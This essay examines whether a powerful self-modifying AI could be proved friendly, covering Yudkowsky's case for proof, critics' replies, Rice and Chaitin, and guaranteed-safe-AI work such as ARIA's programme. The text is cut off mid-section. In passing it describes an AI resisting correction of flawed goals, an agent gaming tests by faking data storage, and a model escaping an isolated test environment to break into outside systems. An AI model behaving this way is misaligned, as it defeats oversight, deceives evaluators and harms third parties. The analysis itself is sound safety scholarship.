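# Can a Powerful Self-Modifying AI Be Proved Friendly? The Argument That Complex Systems Resist Proof

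## The argument, where it came from, and the ideas it uses

Friendly AI is the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals benefit humans and stay beneficial as the system changes itself. Yudkowsky, who was writing about the subject by 2001, came to want more than good behaviour in tests. He wanted a mathematical proof, finished before anyone switched the system on, that its goals would hold. Other researchers answered that no such proof could exist for a system of that power. The dispute began on mailing lists and blogs in the 2000s and later moved into academic papers, and it draws on some of the best-known theorems of mathematical logic. The sceptics' central argument is short:

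1. Friendliness is a non-trivial property of an AI.
2. A powerful self-modifying AI, one that replaces its own program or builds its own successor, is a highly complex system.
3. Nobody can prove non-trivial properties of highly complex systems.
4. So nobody can prove that a powerful self-modifying AI is friendly.

The conclusion follows as long as "non-trivial" and "highly complex" each keep one meaning throughout. Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. In ordinary speech a non-trivial property is a deep or difficult one, but in Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about programs, it is merely a property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Premise 2 is less safe than it sounds, because complexity could mean the length of the program, the number of parts that affect one another, or the difficulty of predicting what the system will do. These measures can disagree, since a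 very short program can behave in ways that nobody can foresee.

The problem is with premise 3, which is false if taken literally, because engineers routinely prove that computer chips with many millions of parts do what their designers specified. Defenders of the argument must therefore mean something narrower, and people have proposed each of the theorems of Gödel, Rice, Chaitin and Löb as that narrower claim.

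### Why anyone wanted a proof

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, started from the prospect that an AI able to improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than humans. His design rule was therefore that no safety measure may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such a measure could work well for a time but would then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not restrain the system by force. Without deception or force, safety depends on the AI's own goals being right.

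They may also have to be right the first time. Most software is released with faults that its makers repair later, but Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for a mind that rewrites itself. In a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. He meant this as reassurance that an AI with good goals has a motive to keep them. But an AI with slightly wrong goals has the same motive, so it would have reason to resist a programmer who tried to correct it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later essay, Yudkowsky described a self-improving AI that becomes able to guarantee its own changes, "at which point its values freeze (forever)".

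In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluding that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He had had careful arguments for accepting the risk, but they would have made no difference to the outcome. He decided that the only policy that could have saved him in his earlier ignorance was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) put this aim in technical form, proposing to define friendliness as an invariant (a condition that stays true through every change) that someone can prove a self-improving system obeys.

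Yudkowsky gave a numerical reason for seeking proof rather than relying on very careful engineering in a 2013 exchange about *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. Kaj Sotala co-wrote this critique of the programme at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation. Suppose that each time the AI rewrites itself there is a small chance *p* that its goals go astray, independently of the other rewrites. The chance that *n* rewrites in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the billion rewrites Yudkowsky had in mind, if *p* is one in a million, that chance is about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is zero for any practical purpose. Even if *p* is one in a billion, it is only about 37 per cent, and to keep the total risk under one per cent *p* must fall below roughly one in a hundred billion. No amount of testing could establish a figure that low. A proof that covers every permitted rewrite might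 rest on a mistake, but that is a single risk, which does not grow with the number of rewrites.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes very many rewrites, errors that are independent of one another, and nobody able to notice and repair a fault along the way. Sotala and his co-author opposed the plan for different reasons, arguing that the proof might be wrong and that the working system would in any case depart from the theory behind it. They preferred a method that offered 40 per cent safety, with a 40 per cent chance of achieving it, to a 10 per cent chance of perfect safety. Yudkowsky answered that people who settle for a 40 per cent method never examine the problem closely enough to find out that the method's real chance is near zero.

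Ben Goertzel, who was building general-purpose AI systems, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had found no clear statement of the case and had to construct his own. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably improve itself very fast once it was running, and the result would probably be bad for people. Both steps are judgements of likelihood, and neither settles whether a proof of Friendliness is possible.

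### The doubters, and the reply about every possible mind

Shane Legg, a machine learning theorist who later co-founded DeepMind, sketched an impossibility proof around 2006 that did not hold up. In the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he added that provably safe designs would matter little if somebody else's AI had already killed everyone. Richard Loosemore, a critic who studied AI as a complex system, thought that asking for a proof of how a powerful self-modifying AI would behave made as much sense as asking for a proof that no tree could ever evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. Michael Wilson (2005) quoted that comparison on the SL4 mailing list and replied that it showed only which kind of AI to build, namely one open to formal proof, which would resemble software more than an organism.

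In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky himself replied to the objection that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could always rewrite its code and so break any constraint. He pointed out that an AI able to do this would not necessarily want to. He also argued that calling Friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind design and every possible optimization process, by which he meant anything that steers the world towards a narrow target, including natural selection. A single counterexample would refute it. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he wrote that a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false.

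He is right about the logical form, but the size of the number doesn't make the claim false. There are infinitely many fractions, and a half-page proof shows that none of them is the square root of 2. The reply also addresses a slightly different claim from the one in the four premises. A friendly AI with no proof of its friendliness would refute the view that Friendly AI is impossible, but not the view that nobody can prove an AI friendly. Refuting that view requires a design together with a proof that it is friendly.

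The reply does establish that the designer can choose which system to build. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a civil engineer needs only one bridge that can be shown to carry 30-tonne vehicles, and doesn't have to predict whether an arbitrary structure would.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who holds that people cannot fully control advanced AI, put the burden of proof on those who think the control problem can be solved. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he quoted the reply at length and agreed that the problem deserves close study before anyone gives up on it. But he knew of no rigorous argument that it can be solved even in principle, and he noted that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it. This is a fair objection to confidence that AI can be controlled, but it is not evidence that control is impossible.

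Yudkowsky once doubted that an AI could be proved correct. Yampolskiy's paper opens with a page of quotations, including one attributed to "young Eliezer Yudkowsky" that reads, "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!" The paper also quotes the older Yudkowsky, who distinguished two senses of "impossible". It can refer to a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that", and he admitted that he had only ever used it in the weaker sense. Judging which sense a sceptic can justify requires some terms from logic.

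### Programs, formal systems and proofs

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow. For example, a program might start with the number 1, keep adding 2, and stop when it reaches an even number. Because a program is text, other programs can read, copy or alter it, and a self-modifying program alters its own text in the same way. In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, given the program's text and input. Phones and laptops are universal computers, except that their memory is limited.

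Running the add-two program for a billion steps shows only that it has not stopped yet, but a short proof shows that it never will. The program starts at 1, which is odd, and adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, so it never reaches the even number that would make it stop. Proof appeals to people worried about a billion future rewrites because it can cover infinitely many cases, which testing cannot do.

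A formal system, F for short, makes such reasoning exact. It consists of a fixed set of axioms and a fixed set of rules for deriving new statements from old ones. In Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard system for whole numbers, two of the axioms govern addition. Writing S(*x*) for the number after *x*, they are *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*). From these, 2 + 2 = 4 follows in a few steps:

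2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4.

Every step either applies an axiom or replaces a number with its definition. PA also has a principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. With induction, the argument about the add-two program becomes a proof in PA. ZFC set theory is a stronger system in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics.

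A proof in F is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can therefore check a proof line by line without understanding what it is about. This is why, as Yudkowsky stressed, a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He described how chip engineers worked in 2006. A person chose the next intermediate result, a complicated program worked out the details, and a simple checker verified every step. The engineers had to trust the checker, the axioms, and the description of the chip, but not the person or the complicated program.

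Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A machine could go through all possible texts in order of length and check whether each one proves the statement. This search will eventually reach a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and nothing in the search will show that it should be stopped.

A formal system F is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, because a statement and its denial cannot both be true. But a consistent system can prove false statements. For example, a system whose only axiom is "7 is even" and which has no rules of inference never contradicts itself, but the one statement it proves is false. So a proof in a merely consistent system may not be enough to show that an AI is safe.

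The literature on AI safety often confuses "decidable" with "provable". A question about all programs is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. "Does this program's text contain more than a thousand characters?" is decidable, since the algorithm only has to count. "Does this program ever stop?" is undecidable, as Turing showed in 1936, but the answer can still be provable for a particular program. For example, the add-two program never stops, and the proof of that is a few lines long.

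A yes-or-no question about one particular program also cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will answer it correctly. Knowing which one is right requires a proof or some other kind of evidence. Logicians also use "undecidable" in a different sense, for a single statement when F proves neither it nor its denial. "Unprovable in F" is the safer phrase for that.

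### Four claims inside one premise

The phrase "nobody can prove it" in premise 3 can mean at least four things. Each depends on different evidence, and a designer could respond to each differently.

The claim that complex systems resist proof can mean that no general test exists. For example, the owner of an app store might want a scanner that can correctly report, for any app, whether it will ever send out the user's contacts. Rice's theorem rules out such a scanner, but the owner can still be certain about a torch app whose code only switches a light on and off. Yudkowsky made the same point with arithmetic. No method can tell, for an arbitrary computing system, whether it multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers still build chips that do, because they stick to designs they understand. If the lack of a general test is the only obstacle, a designer can build a system that has a proof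 and refuse to run any that lacks one.

A sceptic might mean instead that a particular AI's safety has no proof in F. Suppose a woman spent Tuesday evening at home alone, with no witness. She cannot prove this in a court that does not admit her diary, but she might in a court that does. In the same way, a true statement with no proof in PA may have one in ZFC, so "unprovable" has a definite meaning only when the system is named. Moving to a stronger system can help, but it requires trusting that system's axioms as well.

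A proof may also exist but take too long to carry out. Anyone can show that exactly one combination opens a four-dial bicycle lock by trying all 10,000. The same method works in principle for a lock with twenty dials, but at one try per second it would take about three trillion years. A cleverer argument, perhaps based on the shape of the mechanism inside the lock, might cut the work to an afternoon, and so might using a different lock. A claim that a proof would take too long always depends on the methods and machines available, whereas Rice's and Gödel's theorems do not.

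The last possibility is that nobody can state the property to be proved. A surveyor can certify that a beam will bear two tonnes, but cannot certify that even a simple house will be a happy one to live in until someone says in measurable terms what that requires. More computing power or stronger axioms would not help, because there is as yet no statement to prove. The other three claims all presuppose such a statement, which for friendliness somebody would first have to write.

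## What a proof of friendliness would be a proof of

A theorem needs an exact predicate, a condition that any given system either meets or fails. Premise 1 of the sceptics' argument treats friendliness as such a condition, but people who talk about proving an AI friendly have meant several conditions. These range from an AI having good effects on the whole world to a program never sending one particular command. The choice of condition determines how much the prover has to assume about the world outside the computer.

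### Outcomes in the world and facts about the program

A proof of friendliness would most naturally be a proof that running the AI leads to good outcomes for people. The physicist Max Tegmark asked for something close to this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he wanted serious harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Proving this would require describing the relevant physics, the state of the world when the AI starts, and everyone who might interfere. Goertzel, in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. Even an AI with perfect goals would then cause a catastrophe if its IQ exceeded 1,000. The prover can assume that no such aliens exist, but then the theorem gives no guarantee if they do.

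A proof of friendliness would also rest on assumptions about physics. Goertzel pointed out that someone in the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible from the physics of the day. Every step of that proof might have been correct, but its conclusion would have been false because the physics it assumed was incomplete.

Yudkowsky replied, in a comment on an earlier version of Goertzel's post, that he wanted to prove things only about what happens inside a computer's processor, which is highly deterministic, and not that physical outcomes would be good. The theorem would be something like "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", together with a guarantee that the AI preserves this whole property when it modifies itself. Goertzel accepted the correction and called such an AI internally Friendly, as opposed to physically Friendly.

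His post also contains a simple model that makes the difference exact. Write *a*(*t*) for the state of the AI at time *t* and *w*(*t*) for the state of the world around it. Then

*a*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*a*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

*w*(*t* + 1) = *r*(*a*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

The function *q* describes how the AI responds to the world, and *r* describes how the world responds to the AI. The designers wrote *q* and can read it, but nobody has a full description of *r*. A proof of physical friendliness needs both functions. A proof of internal friendliness doesn't need *r*, because it can cover every possible sequence of world states, whether or not the real world would ever produce it. The prover has to assume only that the hardware carries out *q* correctly.

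Turning "try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs" into a predicate takes some work. In the simplest version, the AI assigns a probability P(*w*) to each possible state of the world *w*, and a number U(*x*, *w*) to how good the result of action *x* would be in that state. It takes the action with the highest expected value, ΣP(*w*)U(*x*, *w*). Whether a program does this for every input is a definite question. No real computer could consider every action, so a practical theorem would be about the best action among those the program examines.

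Such a theorem can be true of a program whose beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose a program dispatches ambulances by the fastest route, and a flood has just destroyed a bridge that is still on the program's map. When the program sends ambulances to the missing bridge, it is maximising its goal function given its beliefs, as its designers proved it would.

An AI whose goal is to turn the planet into paperclips could also satisfy the same theorem, so the internal property amounts to friendliness only if someone has supplied a good U. Preserving the goal through self-modification protects bad goals too, and whether a program can do it at all is a separate problem. Proving that it does also requires an assumption about the environment, that nobody else rewrites the program. Goertzel considered an AI that looks after simulated people inside one large computer, where nearly everything that matters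 to them is internal, and noted that somebody outside could still attack the machine.

Many of the arguments that nobody could prove an AI friendly are about *r*. The hostile aliens, the next revolution in physics and the unpredictable reactions of billions of people all concern how the world responds to the AI. None of them counts against a theorem about the AI's own reasoning. The world's role also affects Premise 1, because Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, and the same program might do good in one world and harm in another.

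The distinction doesn't answer every objection, because Goertzel also brought up Gödel's theorem, which does apply to internal proofs. Proving only internal friendliness also gives up a lot, since Goertzel valued it mainly as a step towards physical friendliness. Most people who worry about AI would probably agree, because they care more about surviving than about how well the machine reasons.

### Narrow properties, safety and liveness

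A designer can try to prove a much weaker property, such as "This program never sends the command to open valve 7." That property doesn't involve goals or beliefs, and proving it again requires assuming only that the hardware works. But the proof guarantees that the valve stays shut only if there is no other way to open it. If the program can phone an engineer and ask for the valve to be opened, the valve may open even though the theorem is true.

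Computer scientists call this a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. For a lift, "it never moves with its doors open" is a safety property and "it eventually answers every call" is a liveness property. Seeing the lift move once with its doors open is enough to show that it has broken the first. But no amount of waiting can show that it has broken the second, because the lift might still come.

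Formally, a run of a system is an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. Any property of runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

Friendliness needs both safety and liveness. A computer that is switched off never sends a forbidden command, so prohibitions alone cannot make an AI beneficial. Proving liveness usually requires more assumptions about the environment. A lift cannot answer calls during a power cut, so the proof has to assume that the power comes back. A guarantee that the lift will eventually answer is also weak, since "eventually" could mean a million years. "The lift answers every call within five minutes" is more useful, but the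 deadline makes it a safety property, because the lift has visibly failed if a call is still unanswered after five minutes.

### When the definition is wrong

Even a correct proof is of little use if it starts from the wrong definition. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, made this objection in a comment. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the comment in a critique of Yudkowsky's institute, excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Dai feared that people would prove a design safe and then find a mistake in the proof, or in the formal definition of "safety" behind it. He said both kinds of mistake were still common in cryptography after decades of research.

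For example, a definition of security might allow an attacker to read every encrypted message but not to measure how long the computer took to encrypt each one. Attackers have recovered secret keys from such timings. The proofs were still correct, but they covered only a weaker attacker. Wei Dai expected a proof of friendliness to be more error-prone than these proofs, without decades to refine the definitions.

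Karnofsky thought the comment understated the danger. A definition might fail to capture the programmers' values, or the values themselves might lead to disaster even if the definition captured them perfectly. The AI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that shows only after the AI has greatly changed its surroundings. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the case for the AI's goals. He admitted he had no tight argument for this number, so it is not worth much, but a proof checker would miss all the failures he listed.

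Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, found the same weakness in ordinary software and divided it into a requirement gap, between what people want and what they have written down, and a model gap, between the real world and the prover's description of it. In one of their examples, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data for other programs, but the written requirements did not state that the program must store the data it receives. The agent made it six times faster, and it passed every test, but it no longer stored the data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the new program regenerated it whenever a test requested it.

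According to the argument that complex systems resist proof, nobody can generally certify, in an open and changing world, that a formal specification captures what people want or that a model captures everything important about the world. People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state the rule against it, and some of their wishes occur to them only when they see the system working. A more detailed model does not solve the problem, because no proof inside it can show that it leaves out nothing important.

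In a small, closed problem the gaps can disappear. An 8-bit adder, for example, is a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255 and gives the remainder after division by 256. There are 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, each with one right answer, so anyone who cares only about the answers can state exactly what they want. If they also care about how hot the circuit gets, they need another requirement and a model of heat.

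This informal argument is about what people can certify. It does not show that friendliness cannot be defined, since somebody might write down the right definition and be unable to prove it right. But human welfare is much more like the open world than like the adder, and a powerful AI would search for loopholes far harder than the agent that stopped storing data did.

The usual reply is that a proof of a limited property still removes one class of failure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification for this reason but accepts that it cannot remove every risk. Andrew Dickson, a critic of larger claims for the method, gives an example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed,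 and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. Removing the software risk would lower the overall risk from about 50 per cent to 40, if the other risks stayed the same.

Dickson argued that an improvement of that size is well worth having, even though most of the risk remains. The reply is weaker against an intelligent opponent, which, unlike the Martian atmosphere, can search for whatever the engineers left unproved. In July 2026 an OpenAI model found such a gap during a cybersecurity test. Krentsel and colleagues recount that it exploited an unknown flaw in a service connected to its supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The people running the test had assumed the environment was isolated without verifying it. A narrow proof is therefore most valuable when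 it covers every route an opponent could take.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. Its proofs are again about outcomes in the physical world, but the prover must write down every assumption about that world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

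For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model might contain the equations for electric current, limits on how fast demand can change, and an assumption that no more than two lines fail at once. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in any year to be below one in 10,000. The verifier would have to prove that the controller meets this requirement in the world the model describes. If a storm brings down three lines at once, a city may lose power even though the theorem is true, because the theorem assumes that no more than two fail.

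Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, objected in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time studying the threats directly. Dickson added that no engineered system today comes with such a proof about its physical behaviour. Even self-driving cars, in which companies have invested heavily, use world models that are rough approximations.

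Dickson thought it would be harder still to prove that a new virus is harmless. In his view, predicting its effects precisely would require simulating several years of the virus's activity in a whole human body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. A multi-year project at Google had mapped about a millionth of one human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

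A commenter on the essay replied that supporters of the approach had asked for narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could meet that requirement by checking orders against a list, without simulating anybody. But the list would not help against a virus that wasn't on it, and new viruses were the main worry.

Dalrymple gave a more general answer in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. His world model should let someone prove, for instance, that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent, but it does not have to be a simulator that predicts the weather 15 years ahead. Similarly, anyone can show that a bath will not overflow by comparing how fast the tap fills it with how fast the drain empties it, without tracking how the water moves. He also expects the assumptions to be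 manageable because the best scientific theories are short, even when the machines built with them are enormously complicated. Perhaps nobody could follow the finished proof, but many thousands of scientists, with help from AI, could check its assumptions.

This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation. It works better for a power grid than for a population, because no short law predicts how millions of people will respond to a persuasive machine. The scientists could also check every assumption in the model and still not notice that it left out one it needed.

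The AI's own beliefs cause a further difficulty. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that the verifier checks one fixed way of behaving against one fixed model, while the AI keeps interacting with the world and interpreting it through its own model. If the AI's model is wrong, the AI could settle into harmful behaviour that persists despite correction. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally and whose errors can be measured, so that the agents can detect and correct departures from their specifications. This would help with mistakes that leave time for correction.

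### From a gatekeeper to verified software

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but notes that reliable simplified models of physical laws are still hard to construct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

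The plan changed within two years. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid for a specialised machine learning team. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

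ARIA also dropped its next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under "clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack what they build. This brings the work closer to proving narrow properties of programs, which requires fewer assumptions about the outside world. Research on world models continues, but Dalrymple said in the 2026 interview that it was still mostly theory. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

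Safeguarded AI seeks proofs about what an AI produces, rather than a proof that the AI itself is friendly. Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they keep it inside a suitable vessel. The AI would work in a sealed container, and people would take out only products, such as software or the design for a mask, that came with proofs. The specification might need some 50 tie-breaking rules so that only one answer could satisfy it, which would stop the AI from hiding anything in a design. Dalrymple guessed that tasks that can be specified this tightly produce between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

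ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly and political agreement looked unlikely. Neither reason shows that the original proofs were impossible. In 2026, Dalrymple still thought people could build a sound case for using a contained superintelligence on narrow tasks, provided humans could reliably check the definition of a safety hazard for each task.

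## Whether complexity makes a property unprovable

Premise 3 of the sceptics' argument, that nobody can prove non-trivial properties of highly complex systems, has strong intuitive appeal. People lose track of what a very complex system will do, and it is hard to see how they could prove anything about a system they cannot follow. But a system can be complex because it is big, because it has no short description, or because its parts interact in ways that nobody can foresee, and these kinds of complexity affect proof differently.

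### Size, description length and emergence

A memory chip is complex in the sense that it has billions of cells, but they are copies of one design, so an engineer who understands one cell and its connections understands most of the chip. Repetition helps with proofs too. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. But engineers can build it as a chain of 64 identical stages, each of which adds two binary digits and the carry from the stage before. Each stage has only eight possible inputs, so engineers can check them all and then prove by induction along the chain that the whole circuit adds correctly. The same proof would work for a billion stages. Size makes proof harder when the parts are all different and each affects many others, because the proof may then have to cover a huge number of separate cases. Even then, the difficulty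 is the amount of work the proof takes.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x*. It measures how briefly the whole object can be described, rather than how many parts it has. A string of a billion zeros has a very low K, because a one-line program can print it. The record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a billion, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings of that length. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two.

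Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that nobody can in practice derive from the rules its parts follow. The usual illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once in steps. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that crawl across the grid, patterns that launch other patterns, and even working computers. One arrangement of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle, which nobody could guess by looking at it. But the pattern's Kolmogorov complexity stays tiny throughout, because a short program can recreate any stage by applying the rules.

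### Loosemore's argument from emergence

The critic who compared proving an AI's behaviour to proving that no tree could evolve red smiley faces was thinking of emergence. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) describes what happens when someone connects many simple elements that each compute a little, exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some lock into one state. A few produce orderly large-scale patterns, and Loosemore called these systems Complex, with a capital C, to distinguish them from merely complicated ones. No mathematical analysis seemed able to derive the patterns from the rules for the elements. He argued that mathematics has only ever been able to solve a tiny fraction of the problems that anyone can write down, so he did not blame the difficulty on a shortage of clever mathematicians.

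Loosemore mainly objected to how he thought Yudkowsky and others planned to build AI. They wanted a finished system that would reason according to probability theory, and he thought they planned to build it out of small components that did the same. He argued that in the systems he knew, the whole almost never behaved like its parts. He expected the trouble to come from the machinery an AI uses to form new concepts and connect them to the world, because that machinery has to adapt, and adaptive parts tend to make a system Complex. He later urged researchers to build many different systems and find out by experiment how each one's mechanisms relate to its overall behaviour.

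The claim about Friendly AI was a corollary. If every AI that works is Complex, then "guarantees are impossible", although Loosemore allowed that there might be other indications of friendliness. He was also less certain of the premise than his tone suggested. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he wrote that an AI of Yudkowsky's kind might not be Complex, and claimed only "overwhelming indications" that it would be.

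Loosemore's example was the Game of Life. He was sure that nobody would ever find a function that takes in its rules and outputs all the regular forms that appear in it. A crude search can do much of this. It runs every finite pattern for more and more steps and reports each one that reappears, either in the same place or elsewhere. Given unlimited time, it would list every pattern that repeats or travels. It isn't what Loosemore wanted, because it is hopelessly slow for large patterns and doesn't show why the forms arise. No method can take any starting pattern and correctly report whether it will die out, but people can still prove things about particular patterns. The glider, a pattern of five cells, returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Since the rules are the same everywhere, it will travel for ever across an otherwise empty grid.

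The Game of Life is a very clear case of emergence, yet some of its properties even have a short proof that covers every pattern at once. A dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead at the next step, so life can spread by at most one cell per step in any direction. If the nearest live cell is 1,000 cells away, a given cell will stay dead for at least the next 999 steps. This holds even for patterns nobody has ever seen and for patterns that work as computers running programs nobody understands.

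Loosemore could fairly answer that friendliness differs from the speed limit, which holds over the whole grid because it holds around every cell. Nobody can check friendliness one component at a time. His argument is therefore stronger against a proof that an AI will behave well overall than against a proof that it will never break some fixed rule.

### Predicting a system and proving something about it

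In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) conceded that proving an AI friendly would be impossible if it meant predicting much more than what the AI was trying to achieve. But he thought a proof required only that prediction. Anything could emerge in the rest of the system as long as the AI's goals stayed within certain bounds. Designers could arrange this by controlling how the components interact, which would make the system Complex in some respects and not in others.

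Suppose, for example, that a bank's computer can change a balance only through a transfer, which takes from one account exactly what it adds to another. Thousands of customers may produce booms, panics and fashions that no economist could predict, but the total in all the accounts will never change. Proving this only requires checking that a single transfer leaves the total unchanged. The proof would fail if some other part of the software could alter a balance directly, so the designers must also prove that no other part can.

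Wilson's reply shows that emergence in one part of a system need not prevent proofs about another. Whether anyone could build a powerful AI this way was a separate question. Wilson believed it was possible with unlimited computing power, and he also thought a practical design existed, though he called that a personal opinion. So far AI has developed more as Loosemore expected. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, whose makers train them and then test them to find out what they can do. Designers do not know how to give such a network a goal that is walled off from the rest of it, as the bank walls off its balances.

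Computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is a more exact version of the idea that complex behaviour cannot be analysed. Some calculations have shortcuts. For example, the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the sum of the first million whole numbers, 500,000,500,000, without adding them one by one. An irreducible system has no such shortcut, so finding its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of computation.

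In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) cited Wolfram's idea and added a short argument. A person who could predict a superintelligence's every decision could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. He concluded that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer.

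Proving that a system has a property does not require predicting its actions, so unpredictability does not by itself make a property unprovable. Yampolskiy gave the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers did not know which chess moves it would make. But if a chess program always picks its move from a list of the legal ones, someone who has verified the code that makes the list can prove, without being good at chess, that the program will never play an illegal move. Yampolskiy also quoted a principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that an agent designing a smarter agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. A proof of friendliness is supposed to solve this problem.

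Irreducibility does matter when a property depends on the details of a long run. If there is no shortcut, finding out whether a certain cell is alive at step one trillion takes about a trillion steps of work. But the speed limit in the Game of Life can be proved without simulation, and some irreducible systems become predictable when the details are ignored. Yampolskiy quoted work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who took cellular automata (grids of cells with fixed rules, like the Game of Life) and found simpler automata that reproduced their large-scale behaviour without the small-scale detail. It is an open question whether friendliness is more like the large-scale behaviour or the single cell, and we can't settle it from irreducibility alone.

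### Chaitin's theorem

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a theorem in the 1970s that connects Kolmogorov complexity with unprovability. For any sound formal system F that can express ordinary arithmetic, there is a number *c* such that F never proves "K(*x*) > *c*" for any particular string *x*, where K(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*. Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

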